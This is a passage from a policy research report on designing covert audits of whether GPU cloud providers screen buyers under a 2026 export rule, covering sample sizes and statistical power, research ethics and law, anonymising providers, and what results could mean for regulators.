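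Researchers can check for this by analysing only the first round, when no provider has had an earlier email. But that leaves 150 providers in each group, which raises the smallest detectable effect to about 15 points. The same limit would apply if someone exposed the study during the second round and the researchers had to discard those replies. The second email also gives every firm another chance to notice the study, so the team should decide in advance whether the first round alone would be enough.

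### When the sample is most of the market

A small population has one advantage for measuring a rate. A study that tests most of the providers in existence leaves few to be uncertain about, and the finite-population correction takes this into account:

corrected margin = usual margin × √[(N − n) ÷ (N − 1)]

If 150 providers rent chips through a website, and the purchase study tests 100 of them and finds that half rent without identifying the owner, the usual margin of error is 9.8 points either way. The finite population correction multiplies that margin by √((N − n) ÷ (N − 1)), where N is the number of providers in the population and n is the number tested. Here the multiplier is √(50 ÷ 149), or 0.58, which reduces the margin to 5.7 points.

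This works only if the 100 are a random sample of the 150. If researchers wrote to all 150 and 100 replied, the formula would give the same 5.7 points, but the missing 50 would be the ones that chose not to answer. Since all or none of those 50 might screen, the true rate could be anywhere from 33 to 67 percent, while the corrected margin would give a range of 44 to 56 percent.

The correction also doesn't apply to the estimated effect of a buyer profile. A team that sent one email to every provider in the world would have no sampling error in its rates, but it still couldn't observe how the providers that heard from the new company would have treated the established one. That uncertainty comes from random assignment and remains even if the list is complete. The correction covers only providers that exist at the time of the study, so predictions about how next year's entrants will behave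 need the larger margin.

### Repeated approaches to the same provider

Two answers from one provider tell researchers less about the market than answers from two providers. If each provider receives m approaches, the number that count for estimating an overall rate is

effective approaches = total approaches ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here ρ (rho) measures how alike a provider's answers are, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they never differ. With two emails to each of 300 providers and ρ at 0.3, the 600 approaches give about as much information as 460 independent ones. For a rate near 30 percent, the margin of error is then about 4 percentage points.

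The banks may have been much more consistent, since the Central Bank of The Bahamas reported that most firms either accepted every approach or declined every one. If ρ was 0.8, Findley and colleagues' 15,563 approaches measured overall rates about as precisely as 6,000 unrelated approaches would have.

When a provider responds consistently to its emails, estimates of overall rates become less precise, but comparisons between profiles become more precise if each provider receives both, which is why pairing works. If the team had sent only new-company emails to some providers and only established-company emails to others, the second email to each provider would have added little. Under either design, the analysis has to group each provider's emails together, or the reported margins of error will be too small.

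Answers from different providers can also be correlated. Two brands may share a sales team, and ten small firms may use the same automated sales agent with its default settings. Those ten firms would then be closer to one observation than to ten, and the researchers may not know that the firms share an agent.

### Several buyer profiles and many comparisons

A large baseline group, like the one in the bank study, makes comparisons more precise only up to a point. With 600 approaches, four risky profiles and a rate near 30 percent, five equal groups of 120 give each comparison a margin of about 11.6 points. The best split makes the baseline twice as large as each risky group (the square root of the number of risky profiles), so 200 approaches against 100, which cuts the margin to 11.0 points. Giving the baseline half of all approaches, 300 against 75, raises the margin back to 11.6 points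 because the risky groups are too small.

Findley and colleagues assigned half of their approaches to baseline conditions and presented this partly as a remedy for multiple comparisons. A large baseline group only partly solves that problem. Its added precision helps a study find more real effects, so false alarms make up a smaller share of the significant results. But each test still has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, and the tests' errors are correlated because they share a baseline. If that baseline is unusually low by chance, every risky profile looks high.

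The compute design needs no common baseline, because its features vary independently, but it still produces a lot of tests. Four features and four outcomes make 16, and if none of the features had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

1 − 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 56%

The simplest correction, called Bonferroni, divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests. With 16 tests, a result counts as significant only if chance would produce it less than about 0.3 percent of the time. This raises the number of replies needed per group from 167 to about 306, or to about 237 if the study tests only one outcome for each of the four features. Bonferroni is too strict when tests overlap. They overlap here because a rise in silence means a fall in at least one other outcome. Less strict corrections exist, but they all reduce statistical power.

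A study that tests fewer comparisons needs fewer approaches. If the registered plan names one main comparison, that comparison needs no correction for multiple testing, and the team can correct the others or label them as exploratory.

### Weighting by market share

To estimate how much of the market's computing power an unknown buyer could rent, researchers can weight each provider by its market share, but this makes the sample behave like a much smaller one. When the shares add up to 1, the effective sample size is

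effective sample = 1 ÷ (sum of the squared shares)

Take 40 providers, of which three have 30, 20 and 13 percent of the market and the other 37 have 1 percent each:

1 ÷ (0.30² + 0.20² + 0.13² + 37 × 0.01²) = 1 ÷ 0.1506 ≈ 6.6

The 40 providers count as fewer than seven. The example is close to the real market for cloud computing as a whole. *Cloud Market Share Trends* (Synergy Research Group, 2025) put Amazon, Microsoft and Google at 29, 20 and 13 percent, and *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) put them at 26, 19 and 16 percent a year later. Haranas lists 21 companies that together hold about 90 percent of the market. If their shares are rescaled to add up to 1, they count as about six by the same calculation. These figures include ordinary servers and storage, so the shares for AI chips are probably somewhat different.

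If one salesperson at the largest company forgets to ask who owns the buyer, the weighted unscreened rate rises by 30 points. Writing to that company ten times through different regional offices would average out such mistakes, but it would also make detection more likely. It seems better to describe the three largest providers separately, with several approaches to each, and calculate a rate for the 37 small ones. Because the small providers have equal shares, the effective sample size for that rate is the full 37.

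One advantage of weighting is that missing the small firms hardly affects the result. Nanos and colleagues estimated that the 84 providers they rated in 2025, out of 209 they tracked, covered 95 percent of the market by volume. The other 125 could change a weighted rate by at most about 5 percentage points, but could change the unweighted share of providers that screen by up to 60.

### Zero failures

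A study may find no unscreened offers at all in some group of providers. This doesn't mean the true rate is zero. If 5 percent of approaches normally ended in an unscreened offer, 60 approaches in a row would still produce none about 4.6 percent of the time (0.95⁶⁰). The highest rate that remains plausible, by the usual 95 percent standard, is

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

For 60 approaches, this is 4.9 percent. For the 25 approaches that the shell-company researchers made in some countries, it is about 11 percent.

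The 60 approaches have to be independent. If researchers approached 30 providers twice each, and every provider gave the same answer both times, the study would have only 30 independent observations and the bound would be 9.5 percent. If 40 of the 60 approaches got no answer and none led to an unscreened offer, the researchers could say that a stranger's email rarely leads to such an offer. But they would have only 20 observations of providers that reply, so the bound for those providers would be 14 percent.

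### Telling a precise null from an uninformative one

A null result, in which the groups don't differ significantly, can mean that the buyer's risk makes little difference or that the study was too small to detect an effect. The confidence interval shows which. Suppose that in two studies, exactly half of the replies to each company are unscreened offers. With 40 replies per group, the 95 percent interval for the effect runs from −22 to +22 percentage points, so the study can't rule out a strong response to risk. With 1,000 per group, it runs from −4 to +4, and readers can conclude that any average effect is small.

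To conclude that an effect is too small to matter, researchers have to decide how large an effect would matter, and they should do so before seeing the data. If they choose 10 points, they can test whether the confidence interval lies entirely within 10 points of zero. When there is truly no effect and the rates are near 50 percent, an unpaired design needs about 430 replies per group for an 80 percent chance of passing that test. A paired design in which a quarter of providers answer the two companies differently needs about 215 complete pairs. A paired study of 300 providers could barely reach that number if most of them replied to both companies.

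Forecasts can help researchers choose the threshold. The bank researchers surveyed scholars, but a compute study could survey people who run export compliance at cloud companies, who may be better judges.

Within Findley and colleagues' study, a null result on whether banks reply is stronger evidence than a null result on what they ask for, because banks' identity checks were visible only in the 3,532 replies. The researchers calculated that they could detect effects as small as 0.05 standard deviations, or about 2.5 percentage points for a rate near 50 percent. That is about right for a comparison between two halves of 15,000 approaches. Among the replies, the smallest detectable effect is nearly 5 points, even when the comparison splits them in half.

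Small studies can also exaggerate the effects they find. With 100 replies per group and rates near 50 percent, a difference must be at least about 14 percentage points to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 5 points, any significant estimate in the right direction will be at least 2.8 times the true effect.

### What 300 providers could and could not show

The table gives the smallest effects that the proposed study could detect with 80 percent power if about 30 percent of approaches end in the outcome of interest and 30 percent of providers answer their two emails differently.

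| Question | Comparison | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Does the company's age matter? | 300 providers, each hearing from both companies | 9 points |
| Does the company's country matter, or naming its owner? | 300 emails against 300 | 10 points |
| Does a large order matter? | 60 providers, each receiving both orders | 19 points |
| Does age matter more when the email doesn't name the owner? | Four groups of 150 emails | 21 points |
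| Do providers in two countries differ? | 20 providers in each country, two emails each | 33 points |

Correcting for tests of all four features would make these figures about a fifth larger.

The study could therefore measure how often an unknown buyer gets an unscreened offer, to within about 4 percentage points, and whether providers react substantially to a new company. If it sent the same emails to the same 300 providers a year later, it could detect a change of about 9 points in their behavior. This precision is useful because the difference between a market where most providers screen buyers and one where most don't is far larger than these margins.

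A study of this size probably can't detect subtler effects. Banks barely reacted to a company's country, and if GPU clouds react by 3 or 4 points, the study will usually miss it. It would also detect only a very strong reaction to order size (see that row of the table), which is a problem because the November 2026 export rule is mainly about large orders. Sending more emails could help a little, but the number of providers with 768 H100s to rent is limited.

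The study could show almost nothing about a particular provider. A provider that answers two emails by asking for proof of ownership could still make unscreened offers to as many as 78 percent of such buyers. It would take 29 such replies in a row to bring that limit below 10 percent, and a sales team would surely notice the enquiries long before then.

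## Is it ethical and lawful to test providers without telling them?

An unannounced audit of compute providers is probably defensible if its buyers are real, everything they say is true, and the researchers do not publish the names of providers or employees. It still takes people's time without their consent, so the team needs a good reason to run it. Approval from a university committee is not enough. In 2021, researchers who had such approval stopped their study and deleted the data because they had alarmed so many small website operators. The legal risk is modest for a truthful buyer of a few hours' computing, but serious for anyone who lies about who will use the chips.

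### The cost to providers and their staff

Staff at the providers can't agree or decline to take part in the study because they don't know it exists. In the design proposed earlier, 300 providers would receive 600 emails, 60 of which would ask about 768 chips. Suppose 60 percent of the emails get a reply and staff spend half an hour on an enquiry about 64 chips and three hours on one about 768, which may need an engineer and a manager.

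small orders: 324 replies × 0.5 hours = 162 hours

large orders: 36 replies × 3 hours = 108 hours

At $60 an hour, the 270 hours would cost providers $16,200, or an average of $54 each, which is little for one firm. But the large orders make up a tenth of the emails and take 40 percent of those hours, and there are too few of them to detect any but a very strong reaction. It would be fairer to ask about 64 chips, then ask whether the provider would need anything else for an order of several hundred. The answer would describe the provider's policy rather than its behaviour, but it would take a minute to write.

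Findley and colleagues thought that their bank study largely avoided this problem. They wrote in their 2021 draft that they sincerely wanted accounts and that many of the firms would profit from having them as clients. But a dozen companies have no use for thousands of bank accounts, so most of the banks that offered one would get nothing for their effort.

Butler and Desposato (2022), in *Proposing a Compensation Requirement for Audit Studies*, suggest that researchers commit in advance to donating time or money to the communities their study may affect. They expect this to discourage needlessly large studies. A compute audit could put its $16,200 towards a free tool that helps small providers look up a customer's parent company.

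Employees may also suffer for what their firm does. Findley and colleagues note that a bank's whole compliance department can lose their jobs after a major scandal. A salesperson who offers chips without asking who owns the buyer may be following instructions, but is still the easiest person to blame.

A study can also make firms less willing to trust strangers. A post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog argues that researchers could do lasting harm to development work if they deceive institutions that will remember it. In the compute market, genuine start-ups would suffer if salespeople started treating every email from a month-old company as a possible test. Three hundred test emails alone would hardly change anyone's habits, but press coverage of the study might.

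### Why not ask first?

Firms that know about a test may behave differently, as SemiAnalysis's experience with GPU clouds suggests. There is also evidence from the shell-company market, where Findley, Laney and colleagues (2017) followed the covert audit with a survey of the same providers, who this time gave informed consent (*External validity in parallel global field and survey experiments on anonymous incorporation*). The two methods produced substantively different results. The comparison supported two common concerns about surveys, that the firms that agree to answer are unusual and that they give answers that make them look good.

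Crabtree and Dhima, in *Auditing ethics*, recommend comparing an audit with other ways of studying the same thing and with doing nothing. For compute providers, a survey would be biased, and inspecting sales files would require either the provider's cooperation or legal power. Providers could consent to an unannounced test sometime in the next year. This would respect their choice and keep the date secret, but those that agreed would probably be the careful ones.

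In their summary of the published article, the bank researchers Findley and colleagues also defend "studying up", which means using research to hold rich and powerful actors to account. Social scientists have often studied people who had little say in whether they were studied, whereas a global bank has lawyers, lobbyists and a public duty to keep criminals out. The argument applies well to the largest cloud companies, but it is much weaker for a GPU cloud with twenty employees and weaker still for the employee who answers its email.

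### When does an email to a company count as research on a person?

In the United States, university institutional review boards (IRBs) review research on human subjects. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Definitions for purposes of this policy* (2020) defines a human subject as a living individual "about whom" a researcher obtains information by intervening or interacting with them, or whose identifiable private information the researcher uses. Emailing a salesperson is an interaction, but if the researcher asks which documents the company requires, the information is about the company.

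University of Nebraska at Kearney's *Does my research involve human subjects?* makes the same distinction and excludes interviews about products or policies from the definition. *Let My Data Go* (2026) audited how data brokers handle requests to delete personal information. Although its researchers wrote as two invented people, the board that reviewed the study also decided that it did not involve human subjects.

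Whether an audit counts as human subjects research depends on what the team records. A compute audit that noted only the provider's requirements probably wouldn't count. If it scored individual salespeople on friendliness, or tracked which of them broke company policy, it would be collecting information about them.

If a board does treat the staff as subjects, it can waive consent under US rules when five conditions hold:

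- The study poses no more than minimal risk.
- Researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver.
- If they use identifiable information, they could not practicably do the study without it.
- The waiver does not harm the subjects' rights or welfare.
- Where appropriate, the researchers tell the subjects about the study afterwards.

Minimal risk means no more harm or discomfort than people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine examinations. Every day, salespeople answer enquiries that don't lead to a sale, but they don't ordinarily risk their jobs by doing so. The case for a waiver of informed consent therefore depends heavily on keeping employers from learning which employee wrote which reply.

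Ethics boards can reach different conclusions about the same study. Pedersen (2022) describes an experiment that teams in several European countries proposed with the same design, and that received three different ethical evaluations. Boards in Britain and Denmark required different ways of telling participants about the experiment afterwards. The Danish team withdrew because its board's requirement would have damaged the research too much, and the British requirement increased the risk of a backlash. Researchers who run a compute audit with colleagues in four countries should expect similar problems.

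#### The 2020 principles for political scientists

In April 2020, the American Political Science Association (APSA), the discipline's main professional body in the United States, adopted a broader set of standards, its *Principles and Guidance for Human Subjects Research*. Under these standards, researchers can't leave ethical judgement to a review board. They should generally seek consent from the people they directly engage, especially if those people might well refuse. That counts against a compute audit, since a provider with weak checks has a strong reason to refuse.

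However, the principles allow researchers to forgo consent in some cases. Relevant considerations include whether the risk is minimal, whether the study would fail if researchers sought consent, and whether the subject is a powerful institution. APSA endorses a Canadian policy under which researchers do not need an organisation's permission to study it critically, but warns that they may still need permission from the individuals they deal with.

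Under APSA's guidance on public officials, harm to reputation or employability is more acceptable for a school superintendent, who shapes policy, than for a teacher, who carries it out. By analogy, an audit may embarrass the executives who decided not to check buyers, but it should protect the salesperson.

### Invented buyers and real ones

The finance researchers changed their method between studies.

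| | First shell-company audit | Bank study |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Invented consultants | Research assistants using their own names |
| Buyer | Nobody | Legally formed companies |
| Facts about the buyer | False | True |
| Intention to buy | None | The team planned to open some accounts |
| Research purpose | Withheld | Withheld |

Invented buyers give researchers more freedom. The shell-company team could create a Yemeni consultant who worked for Muslim charities, but a team with real companies can test only profiles it can assemble honestly. Some researchers think this freedom justifies the deception. After British members of parliament complained about receiving emails from fictional constituents, Gaddis and Crabtree (2021) defended the practice in *Sending politicians fake emails is sometimes necessary*, arguing that researchers would understand much less about discrimination without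 audit studies.

Invented buyers also pose a practical problem in a study of identity checks, because they have no genuine documents to show. *Let My Data Go* refused to make up identity documents, so it excluded brokers that demanded sensitive details such as a government ID. It left 85 brokers out of its deletion test because they asked for too much personal information. In a KYC audit, the providers that ask for identification are the careful ones. An email study can record the request and stop, but a purchase under a false name could go no further without a forged document, whereas a real company can supply a genuine one.

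Whether the bank study deceived anyone depends on the definition of deception. Findley and colleagues say it involved no active deception. This fits Brigham Young University's guidance to researchers, *Deception and Incomplete Disclosure*, which treats incomplete disclosure separately from false or misleading information. APSA counts covert research as deception in itself, and also counts true statements worded to mislead.

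Parts of the bank study look doubtful by APSA's standard. An assistant who wrote that the business had brought in "more than" $500,000 was telling the truth, but the total was about $30 million. The assistants also disguised their internet location. The claim that the owner would never reveal his identity is hard to reconcile with a plan to open accounts, unless he intended to abandon any bank that asked for his passport.

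The proposed compute enquiry has the same problem, since the team would ask for a price without planning to buy. The team should tell the review board that the email creates a false impression, and argue that the harm is small enough to accept.

Using genuine buyers would remove most of the deception. *Advantages, challenges and limitations of audit experiments with constituents* describes a British study in which real constituents wrote to their members of parliament to express their own opinions. Similarly, twelve start-ups that needed chips could each write to 50 providers, for a total of 600 approaches, and share the replies with researchers. The team could randomly choose which providers each start-up contacted and whether each email named the start-up's owner. But the new and established firms would differ in many ways besides age, and a start-up might not want to risk its relationship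 with a future supplier.

### The privacy study that alarmed small websites

In 2021 researchers at Princeton University and Radboud University tested how websites handle people's requests to see the data held about them, a right under European and Californian privacy laws. An automated system searched each site for a suitable address and, if it found a likely enough match, sent emails that imitated enquiries from ordinary users. Mayer, the study's lead researcher, said in a statement that Princeton's review board had decided this was not human-subjects research because the emails asked about websites' practices and did not seek personal information.

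Many recipients took the emails for a legal threat. The news site Domain Name Wire reports that the emails ended by citing a deadline for replying. They mentioned neither Princeton nor a research project, and left some recipients afraid of an investigation or a lawsuit, according to MediaPost's *Princeton Apologizes For Controversial 'Secret Shopper' Privacy Study*. Mishcon de Reya's *Data ethics concerns halt academic study into subject access requests* reports that many recipients were small or unfunded and that several consulted lawyers. The law firm thought the study might also have made it harder for real people to use their rights. A compute audit could do the same kind of harm to real start-ups.

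The team stopped sending emails on December 15, 2021. Mayer apologised, accepted responsibility, and wrote to recipients to identify the study and tell them to disregard the earlier email. On December 31 the team deleted all the responses, so the study could no longer use them, even though recipients had already spent time, and in some cases money, dealing with the emails.

The review board had asked whether the emails sought information about people, but that question doesn't address the burden on someone who runs a website alone. A large company has a privacy office that answers such letters every day, whereas a hobbyist who gets a stranger's email citing a statute and a deadline may not know that the California law covers only businesses above certain sizes or those that trade heavily in data.

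Small GPU clouds could react similarly to an email about export control, particularly while they are still working out what the November 2026 rule requires. The proposed enquiry mentions no law, penalty or deadline, and it should not add any. Both finance studies included emails that referred to penalties, and copying those into a compute audit could cause the same alarm. A person should also check every address, which is feasible for 300 providers.

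### What the law allows

The law depends on where the tester, the provider and the machine are, so a real study would need a lawyer's advice in each country.

#### Fraud and false statements

Findley and colleagues avoided false statements partly because lying to a bank in writing can be a crime. Compute providers aren't banks, but general fraud law still covers lies told to them. In the 2025 case Kousisis v. United States, the Supreme Court held that someone who uses a material lie to obtain money or property can be guilty of federal fraud even without intending to cause the victim a financial loss. A tester who lied about who would use a machine might therefore be at legal risk even after paying the full price. The Singapore prosecutions over servers also concern alleged lies about end users.

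Lying to a website rather than a person would not necessarily protect researchers legally. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) argues that ethical guidelines on deception need adapting to computer security, where researchers often deceive a computer system rather than a person. But British fraud law expressly covers false statements submitted to a machine.

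The audit's preparations must be truthful too. When the new companies open bank accounts, their owners must tell the banks what the companies are for. The owners must also file accurate ownership records and tax returns.

#### Terms of service and computer misuse

Anyone who opens a cloud account accepts terms that may require accurate registration details, limit the number of accounts per customer, or restrict the publication of performance tests. A tester who breaks them may lose the account and could face a claim for damages. The team should read the terms of all 100 providers in the purchase study and leave out any that forbid what it plans to do. The team doesn't need to publish the rented chip's speed, because the benchmark only gives the chip something harmless to run.

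Breaking a contract is not normally a crime. The main US computer-misuse law forbids people to access a computer without authorisation. In 2020 a federal court concluded that researchers who wanted to create fictitious accounts to test job websites for discrimination would not break that law merely by violating the sites' terms of service. The Supreme Court also read the law narrowly in 2021, in a case about a police officer who misused a database he was allowed to access. A tester who pays for a machine and uses only that machine should be safe, but one who tries to get round a quota or looks for other customers' data would not be. Other countries' laws may differ.

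#### Personal data

Providers' replies contain staff names, email addresses and sometimes telephone numbers. EU data-protection law treats these as personal data even though they relate to work. A European team would need a legal ground for keeping this data and should delete it once the team no longer needs it.

Secrecy is a harder problem because EU data protection law normally requires researchers who collect data directly from people to tell them how it will be used. The law makes an exception when disclosure would ruin the research, but the exception applies more clearly to data from other sources. A team should settle whether it can rely on the exception before writing to European providers. Recording follow-up phone calls raises a similar issue, because California and some other places require everyone on a confidential call to agree to the recording. Researchers can avoid this by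 taking notes instead.

#### Export controls and sanctions

A lawful company from Malaysia can rent one chip for two hours and stay far below the threshold in the export rule. Researchers cannot test whether a provider would supply a restricted buyer, because a successful test would be the transaction that the law forbids. US export regulations also prohibit soliciting a violation, so even an enquiry could be a problem if a company headquartered in China asked for 768 H100s and made clear that it wanted them without the necessary licence. Researchers who only pretended to be such a company would avoid that problem, but they would be making a false statement.

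The team also has to screen the providers for sanctions. Some operators on the market lists may be in sanctioned countries or belong to people on a sanctions list, and renting from them could be illegal however small the order. The team should remove these operators from the sampling frame before sending the first email.

### If a regulator runs the test

A government agency may have legal powers that a university lacks, such as the power to make undercover purchases, but those powers must come from a law that covers the particular test. An American agency cannot exempt a researcher from Malaysian fraud law, and a letter of support from an official does not give a professor an investigator's powers.

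The rules on ethical review also depend on who runs the test and why. The Department of Health and Human Services excludes from its definition of research any information that criminal-justice agencies collect under a law or court order solely for investigations. It also excludes authorised operational work in support of national security. An export-control agency might be able to use one of these exclusions to test providers without going to a review board. A university team that helped in order to publish general findings could not assume that the exclusion covered its own work. According to APSA, researchers who work with a third party keep some ethical responsibility.

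Providers have much more to lose from a test by a government agency, which can fine them or cut off their supply of chips, than from an academic study that reports an average. An agency should therefore show a provider the evidence against it and let it respond. The agency also has to avoid entrapment, which in US law means that officials induced someone to commit a crime that they were not already disposed to commit. A routine request for a price is unlikely to qualify, but pressing a reluctant salesperson with offers of extra money might.

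Independent researchers who want providers to cooperate later have a reason to limit their ties to enforcement agencies. If an agency funds the study or holds the data, it may be able to use the providers' replies in an enforcement case, and outsiders may be able to request them under freedom-of-information law. Even if no agency is involved, a court could order the team to hand over its records, so the team should not promise providers more secrecy than it can guarantee.

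### Naming providers

Publishing names would let customers and chip suppliers identify and reward careful providers, and public embarrassment might change a firm's behaviour faster than a private letter. Anonymous results also weaken the argument for "studying up", since no particular firm can be held accountable for them.

The case against naming providers is stronger. A list of providers that did not ask who owned the buyer would help restricted buyers find them. It would also be unfair, because two emails are weak evidence of a provider's usual practice. Naming only the strict providers would not solve this, since readers who knew the sampling frame could work out the rest.

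Researchers can instead warn firms privately. *GDPR* (2020), an audit of how 334 organisations answered requests for personal data, used only its authors' own data and no forged documents. The authors did not name any organisation or report any to the authorities. They told each organisation that had a flaw what the problem was, how to reproduce it and how to fix it. A team testing compute providers could do the same, while making clear how little evidence it has about any one provider.

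Aggregate results can also identify firms. If researchers reported that two of the three largest providers made unscreened offers, readers could narrow the possibilities to three names. The team should pool the largest firms with perhaps seven others unless they agree to be reported separately. Public data files need similar care, because only one provider may match a given combination of country, size and type of business. The team should not publish replies word for word if a salesperson's colleagues could tell who wrote them.

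#### Telling providers afterwards

Researchers usually owe participants an explanation once a study ends. *Best Practices for Notification Studies for Security and Privacy Issues* (2021) covers studies that email website and network operators. It recommends informing everyone, including the control group, and letting participants opt out. In *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (2020), researchers hid the research purpose in their first two messages to website owners, told all of them later, and removed four who asked to leave.

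This explanation is meant to respect staff, but in a compute audit it could expose them. If the researchers name the companies they used for the enquiries, a manager can search the inbox and find out who answered. It would be safer to tell every provider that it received up to two purchase enquiries during a certain period, without naming the companies. A determined manager might still find the emails, so the notice should explain that the study measured the provider's procedures and is no basis for disciplining anyone.

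Letting providers withdraw can distort the results. Suppose 30 of 150 providers made unscreened offers, a rate of 20 percent. If 10 of those 30 withdraw and no others do, the rate among the remaining 140 is 14 percent. The team could delete the withdrawn replies and publish the number of withdrawals. If it treated those 10 replies as unknown, it would report a range of 13 to 20 percent for all 150 providers.

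### Safeguards for a defensible study

The team should seek ethical review before sending the first email, even if it expects the review board to decide that the study doesn't involve human subjects. For studies that use deception, APSA suggests asking a small sample of people like the participants to assess the study. The team could show the emails to sales and compliance staff from several small providers outside the sample and ask whether they would resent receiving them. A lawyer should check the plan, and the team should keep documents that support every factual claim in the emails.

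The person who signs the emails also needs protection. A provider might put their name on an internal list of suspicious customers or pass it to the authorities. Researchers with permanent jobs can deal with this better than students can. But a salesperson who looks up a professor's name may discover the study, so the team may prefer less prominent staff who understand the risk and agree to it.

Testers should send only the messages and make only the calls that the study design needs. Once the provider has answered, they should promptly tell it that the company will not be going ahead, so that nobody reserves chips or keeps chasing the sale. Testers should pay the normal price and refuse free trial credits.

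Someone with authority to stop the study should read complaints every day. *Navigating the Ethics of Internet Measurement* (2025) found that researchers who scan networks watch for complaints even at weekends and on holidays, and avoid starting scans at weekends because they might not be able to respond quickly. The compute team should do the same. If a provider asks directly whether the enquiry is part of a study, the researcher should say yes. If a recipient seems frightened or mentions hiring a lawyer, the researcher should explain the study at once, even if the team loses the observation.

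Afterwards, the team should replace provider names with codes and keep the key encrypted and separate from the replies. It will need the key to send private notices and to recognise the same firms if it repeats the audit a year later. After that, it should destroy the key, because as long as the key exists, the team can reconstruct the list of providers with weak screening that it decided not to publish.

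## What could the results tell policymakers?

An audit could help a government decide whether to make customer screening compulsory, which providers to supervise most closely, and whether reminding providers of the law is enough to make them comply. An audit can no longer measure what the November 2026 export rule changed, because nobody appears to have tested providers before it took effect. High average compliance may still offer little protection, since a buyer needs only one careless provider. American agencies have used covert tests for decades, and their experience suggests that findings change little unless someone is required to act on them.

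### Is voluntary screening enough?

The November 2026 rule gives providers a reason to learn who owns their customers but does not specify which documents to collect, so how thoroughly they check is still largely voluntary. The share of providers that already demand proof of ownership would show how much a mandate could change. If that share is 90 percent, a mandate would require little change from most providers and would mainly affect the other 10 percent. If it is only 20 percent, a mandate could achieve more, but most of the industry would have to create a new procedure.

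Before they see the results, officials should decide what share of providers willing to sell without screening would make them act. That threshold also determines how precise the study has to be. In the earlier example, where 60 of 150 providers never replied, the share that would sell unscreened could be anywhere from 20 to 60 percent. That range is precise enough for a government that would act at 15 percent, but one that would act only at 40 percent needs the follow-up calls to narrow it.

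American sellers of shell companies are a discouraging example of voluntary screening. No US rule required them to identify owners, and about two in five of their replies offered a company without asking for identification. Compute providers may do better because they risk losing their supply of chips.

Researchers should report results for small and large orders separately. If only the sales teams that handle large orders demanded proof of identity, the case for the 2024 draft's proposal to identify every customer would be weaker. A government could still require that proof for orders above some threshold.

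### One careless provider may be enough

A buyer who fails at one provider can try another. If a share u of approaches end in an unscreened offer, and a buyer tries k providers at random, the chance of at least one such offer is

1 − (1 − u)^k

With u at 10 percent and ten providers, this is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent.

| Unscreened rate | Chance of an offer from 10 providers | Chance from 30 providers |
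|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | over 99% |
| 10% | 65% | 96% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% |
| 1% | 10% | 26% |

If a policy cut the share of careless providers from 20 to 10 percent, a buyer who tried ten providers would still find a careless one about two times in three. The share would have to fall to about 1 percent for that buyer to fail nine times in ten.

These figures exaggerate the danger for large orders, because few providers can fill them. Suppose 30 of 300 providers offer chips without screening the buyer, but only 3 of the 30 have 758 H100s to rent, the number that crosses the export threshold. A buyer who wants that many has only 3 possible sellers. The buyer could rent many small lots from different providers. Those lots could run a finished model, but they would be much less useful for training a large one, which requires very fast connections between chips.

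For large orders, policymakers should look at compliance rates weighted by each provider's capacity. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run about 60% of the world's AI data centres, according to *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025). If all three screened every buyer, most of the market would be screened even if the small providers screened no one. Ramzanali still recommends a federal law requiring KYC checks.

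A small share of the market can also be a lot of chips. If careless providers held 2 percent of a market of one million H100s, they would have 20,000, more than 26 times the number that crosses the threshold. A study should therefore estimate how many chips an unknown buyer could rent, as well as the percentage. It should report the number in broad bands so that readers can't identify the firms.

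### Where should supervision go?

A regulator that can't inspect every provider could use an audit to choose which kinds to inspect. If researchers sent two emails to each of 76 resellers and 200 firms that run their own hardware, they could detect a difference of about 14 percentage points in how often the two groups screen customers. They couldn't say why the groups differed, but a regulator doesn't need to know that to decide where to send inspectors.

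The group with the worst rate isn't always the best target. Suppose resellers make unscreened offers 40 percent of the time and have 200 chips each to rent, while hardware owners make them 10 percent of the time and have 4,000 each. The average number of poorly screened chips behind each inspection is then

resellers: 0.40 × 200 = 80

hardware owners: 0.10 × 4,000 = 400

Comparisons between countries could also influence policy. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the November rule, BIS says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions or new licence requirements for chips. An audit would be weak evidence for penalties that severe, because it would cover too few providers in each country and because a company's carelessness does not prove that its government tolerates evasion.

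An audit would be more useful for checking whether a country deserves its reputation. The shell-company audits did this for tax havens. Findley and colleagues think the havens did well in those audits largely because rich countries pressed them to tighten their laws and did less to tighten their own. Providers in Malaysia and Singapore might likewise be stricter than American officials expect.

### Measuring what a rule changed

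To find out whether a rule worked, researchers have to estimate how providers would have behaved without it. One method, difference-in-differences, uses providers outside the rule as a guide. Suppose a future rule covers half of all providers, and the share that ask for proof of ownership changes like this:

| | Before the rule | After the rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered providers | 30% | 55% | +25 points |
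| Other providers | 25% | 35% | +10 points |

effect of the rule = 25 − 10 = 15 percentage points

Screening rose by 25 points among covered providers, but it also rose by 10 points among providers the rule didn't cover, perhaps because chip suppliers had begun to demand it. A before-and-after comparison of the covered providers alone would therefore overstate the rule's effect. Comparing the two groups only afterwards would also overstate it, because 5 points of the 20-point gap existed before the rule.

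The method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule. Researchers can't prove this, but they can check whether the groups changed by similar amounts over several earlier rounds. The estimate will be too low if providers outside the rule tighten their checks because they expect to be covered next, or if covered providers start complying before the rule takes effect. The 2024 draft has been public for almost three years, so some may already have adopted parts of it.

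The study would reliably detect only a large effect. Suppose each group has 150 providers, each provider gets one enquiry per round, and 30 percent answer differently from one round to the next. The smallest effect the study could reliably detect would then be about 17 percentage points, and it would miss the 15-point effect in the example more than a quarter of the time.

#### Why the November 2026 rule is a missed chance

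BIS filed the rule for public inspection on November 16, 2026, and it took effect three days later, Morrison Foerster reports. That was too little time to write to 300 providers, and there was no earlier audit to use, so researchers can't fill in the "before" column of the table.

Finding a comparison group would also have been hard. The licence requirement applies to chips for data centres "wherever located", but BIS says its target is overseas data centres, so providers whose chips are all in the United States may be less affected. Researchers could compare these providers with overseas ones today, but they couldn't tell whether any gap was older than the rule. Archived sign-up pages would show what information providers requested online in 2025, but not what their sales teams did.

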